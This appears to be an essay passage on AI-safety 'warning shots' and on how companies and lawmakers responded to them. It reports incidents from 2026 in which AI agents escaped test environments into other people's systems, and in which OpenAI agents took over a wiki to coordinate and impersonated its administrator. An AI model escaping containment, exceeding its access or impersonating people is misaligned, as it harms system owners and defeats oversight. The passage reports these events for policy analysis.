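Some people expect a "warning shot", an incident alarming enough to make companies and governments act but not bad enough to be a catastrophe. Several possible warning shots occurred in 2026, when AI agents from different companies got out of their test environments and into other people's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training afterwards to improve safety (Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). US lawmakers responded by stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), and METR's president addressed a Senate hearing on 30 September (Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

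Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that his company has repeatedly acted to its own disadvantage, for example by adopting strict biological safeguards and delaying the release of Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these steps disadvantaged the company, but thinks it had to take several of them for other reasons.

Sceptics reply that companies can abandon voluntary measures when they become inconvenient. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz reprints, complains that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Flexibility helps when a threshold was badly chosen, but it also makes unwelcome results easier to explain away. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers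 to good testing. A company facing a deadline may dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then work to justify the dismissal.

Companies can also keep warnings to themselves. In one of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on tasks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for many months before it became public. Moody objects to calling the agents "rogue" because doing so treats software as a person and hides other important issues. He still finds parts of the incident worrying, including the agents' impersonation of the site's administrator.

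The events of 2026 are good evidence that an alarming incident can produce quick, temporary precautions, but much weaker evidence that it will produce lasting limits. Neither the Senate hearing nor the proposed bill by itself required any company to do anything. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks that lasting limits will need shared technical standards, and that nobody can write these yet because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to check. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence.

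Barnett and Thiergart propose a legal requirement that would make inaction harder. A company that relied on evaluations would have to list its assumptions, such as that its tests adequately elicit a model's capabilities and that enough time will pass between a precursor capability and the dangerous one. Outside experts would review the company's reasons for these assumptions, and development would stop if the reasons were inadequate. This would put the burden of proof on the company, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore immediately halt work on the most advanced models, even if no test had shown warning signs.
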